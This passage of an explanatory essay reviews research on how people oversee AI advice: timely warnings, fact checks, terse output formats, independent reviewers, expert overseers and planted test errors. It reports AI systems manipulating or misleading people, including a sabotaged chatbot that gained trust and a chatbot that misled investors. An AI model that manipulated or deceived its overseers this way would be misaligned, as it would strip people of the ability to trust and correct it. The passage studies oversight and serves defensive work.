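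Participants could flag suspicious messages at any time, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. The timely warnings changed what people did without making them report more awareness of the manipulation, so asking overseers how alert they feel may be a poor way to tell whether a safeguard works.

Timely warnings still fail to stop more than half of the manipulation, and people get used to repeated warnings. If the program that issues the warnings also flags good advice, people may reject that advice too, as they rejected accurate corrections after a partisan warning about ChatGPT.

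Training has done somewhat better against misinformation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which teaching people about manipulative techniques in advance helped them tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. But in five other studies, people who learned to spot emotional manipulation got no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Recognising an AI's tricks is only part of what an overseer needs to judge whether it is right.

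### Checking against facts

An overseer who can check an AI's claim against something the AI didn't write has less need to judge how trustworthy the claim sounds. Software can run a program's tests, confirm that a cited case exists or compare a quotation with the original. The debates that worked best used verified quotations. Such checks address persuasive errors because a false quotation fails the check however well the AI argues.

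People use such checks only if they take little effort. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI advice only when checking took less effort than solving the problem without help. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) similarly argues that an explanation has to make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. Only about half of the participants in Liao and Sundar's health-assistant experiment clicked an optional button to check an answer, so an automatic check will probably catch more errors.

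The main drawback is that checking facts settles only some questions. A program can pass its tests and still fail in a case that nobody tested, and every citation in a legal brief can be real while the argument is wrong. Predictions and matters of judgment often can't be checked in time to be useful. Overseers might also become less careful once they see that the facts are correct, just as people in the computer-security experiment trusted a sabotaged chatbot more when it correctly described their screen.

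### Less talk from the AI

Organisations can also limit what the AI can say. A loan system could give only its recommendation, its confidence and the figures it used, with no persuasive paragraph. The policy debates suggest that such limits reduce an AI's influence, though the chatbot in the fund experiment misled investors even with short replies.

A fixed format doesn't stop people from deferring to the AI either. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the simulated AI only displayed the ingredients it recognised and a ranked list of replacements, with no conversation, but people followed it to the wrong ingredient 64% of the time.

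Removing explanations can also leave overseers with less to check. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people an AI's solutions to route-finding and spelling problems with a full explanation, part of one or none. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong solutions compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. In these problems, a full explanation makes a mistake easy to see. For a question such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, a full explanation may mostly make the AI's answer more persuasive, and a shorter one might work better.

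The more drastic option is a reviewer who never sees the AI's answer or arguments. In the quiz, people working alone chose the wrong answer 29.8% of the time. If a reviewer with that error rate worked through the 1,000 recommendations independently, about 15 of the 50 errors would get through, compared with 23 for a reviewer who had heard the AI's argument. But the independent reviewer would also disagree with about 283 good recommendations. Rejecting all of those would lose most of the benefit of an AI that is right 95% of the time.

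This reviewer would be better used to decide which cases need a closer look. The reviewer and the AI would disagree on about 318 cases, including 35 of the 50 errors, and a third person could examine just those. The main drawback is the labour, since someone has to do all 1,000 tasks from scratch. An organisation that can't afford this could have a random sample done independently, which would at least show how often the AI is wrong. No experiment described here has tested such an arrangement with an LLM that has something to gain.

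### Would experts do better?

Defenders of human oversight can fairly reply that most of these results come from amateurs with little at stake. Real overseers know their subject, can take longer over hard cases and may lose their jobs if they approve something disastrous. They also work with the same system for months and can learn its weaknesses. Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise rely more on AI, especially in complex tasks, so experts should be harder to mislead.

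Expertise probably helps people judge an argument in their own field, but it may help less with staying attentive. Anthropic's testers were professionals, and the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, yet more practice within a session made the testers worse at spotting them. The experts who checked assessments of teaching videos missed more than half of the planted errors, though they knew enough to assess the videos themselves.

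The medical research that Buçinca and colleagues review suggests that wrong diagnoses come more often from bias or from putting the facts together badly than from missing knowledge, and that interventions at the moment of decision help doctors more than general teaching about bias. Expert overseers might therefore benefit from well-designed pauses as much as amateurs do, although the null result in psychiatric decisions is a reason for caution.

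Experts can also rely on a system too little, as the national security professionals in Logg's study did when they underused an algorithm's advice. An expert who overrules a good system to protect their own judgment provides no better oversight than an amateur who accepts everything.

Experience improves judgment only if overseers find out when they were wrong. Quiz takers became more sceptical of Claude because they recognised some of its false answers. A loan officer who wrongly turns down an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, and someone who approves flawed code may have moved to another project before it fails.

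### Testing the overseers

Green proposes that governments require evidence that human oversight works instead of assuming it does. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show empirical support for its oversight plan. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This moves much of the responsibility from the individual overseer to the institution. But the process would be slow, and an agency that wants the algorithm could choose evidence that suits it.

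An organisation could get this evidence by planting known mistakes in the work its reviewers check, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and removing them before they affect anyone. It would learn how many mistakes its reviewers catch, and could tell them what they missed, which is feedback that most of the job doesn't provide. It would also need to plant correct cases, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

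Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and because they may be easier to spot than real ones, the results could overstate reviewers' performance. They would still make the law easier to enforce, because a regulator can ask what share of planted errors an overseer catches at the end of a shift, but can't readily check whether the overseer "remains aware" of a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier want the unfinished European standards to draw on current research into automation bias and to hold both developers and users of AI systems accountable.
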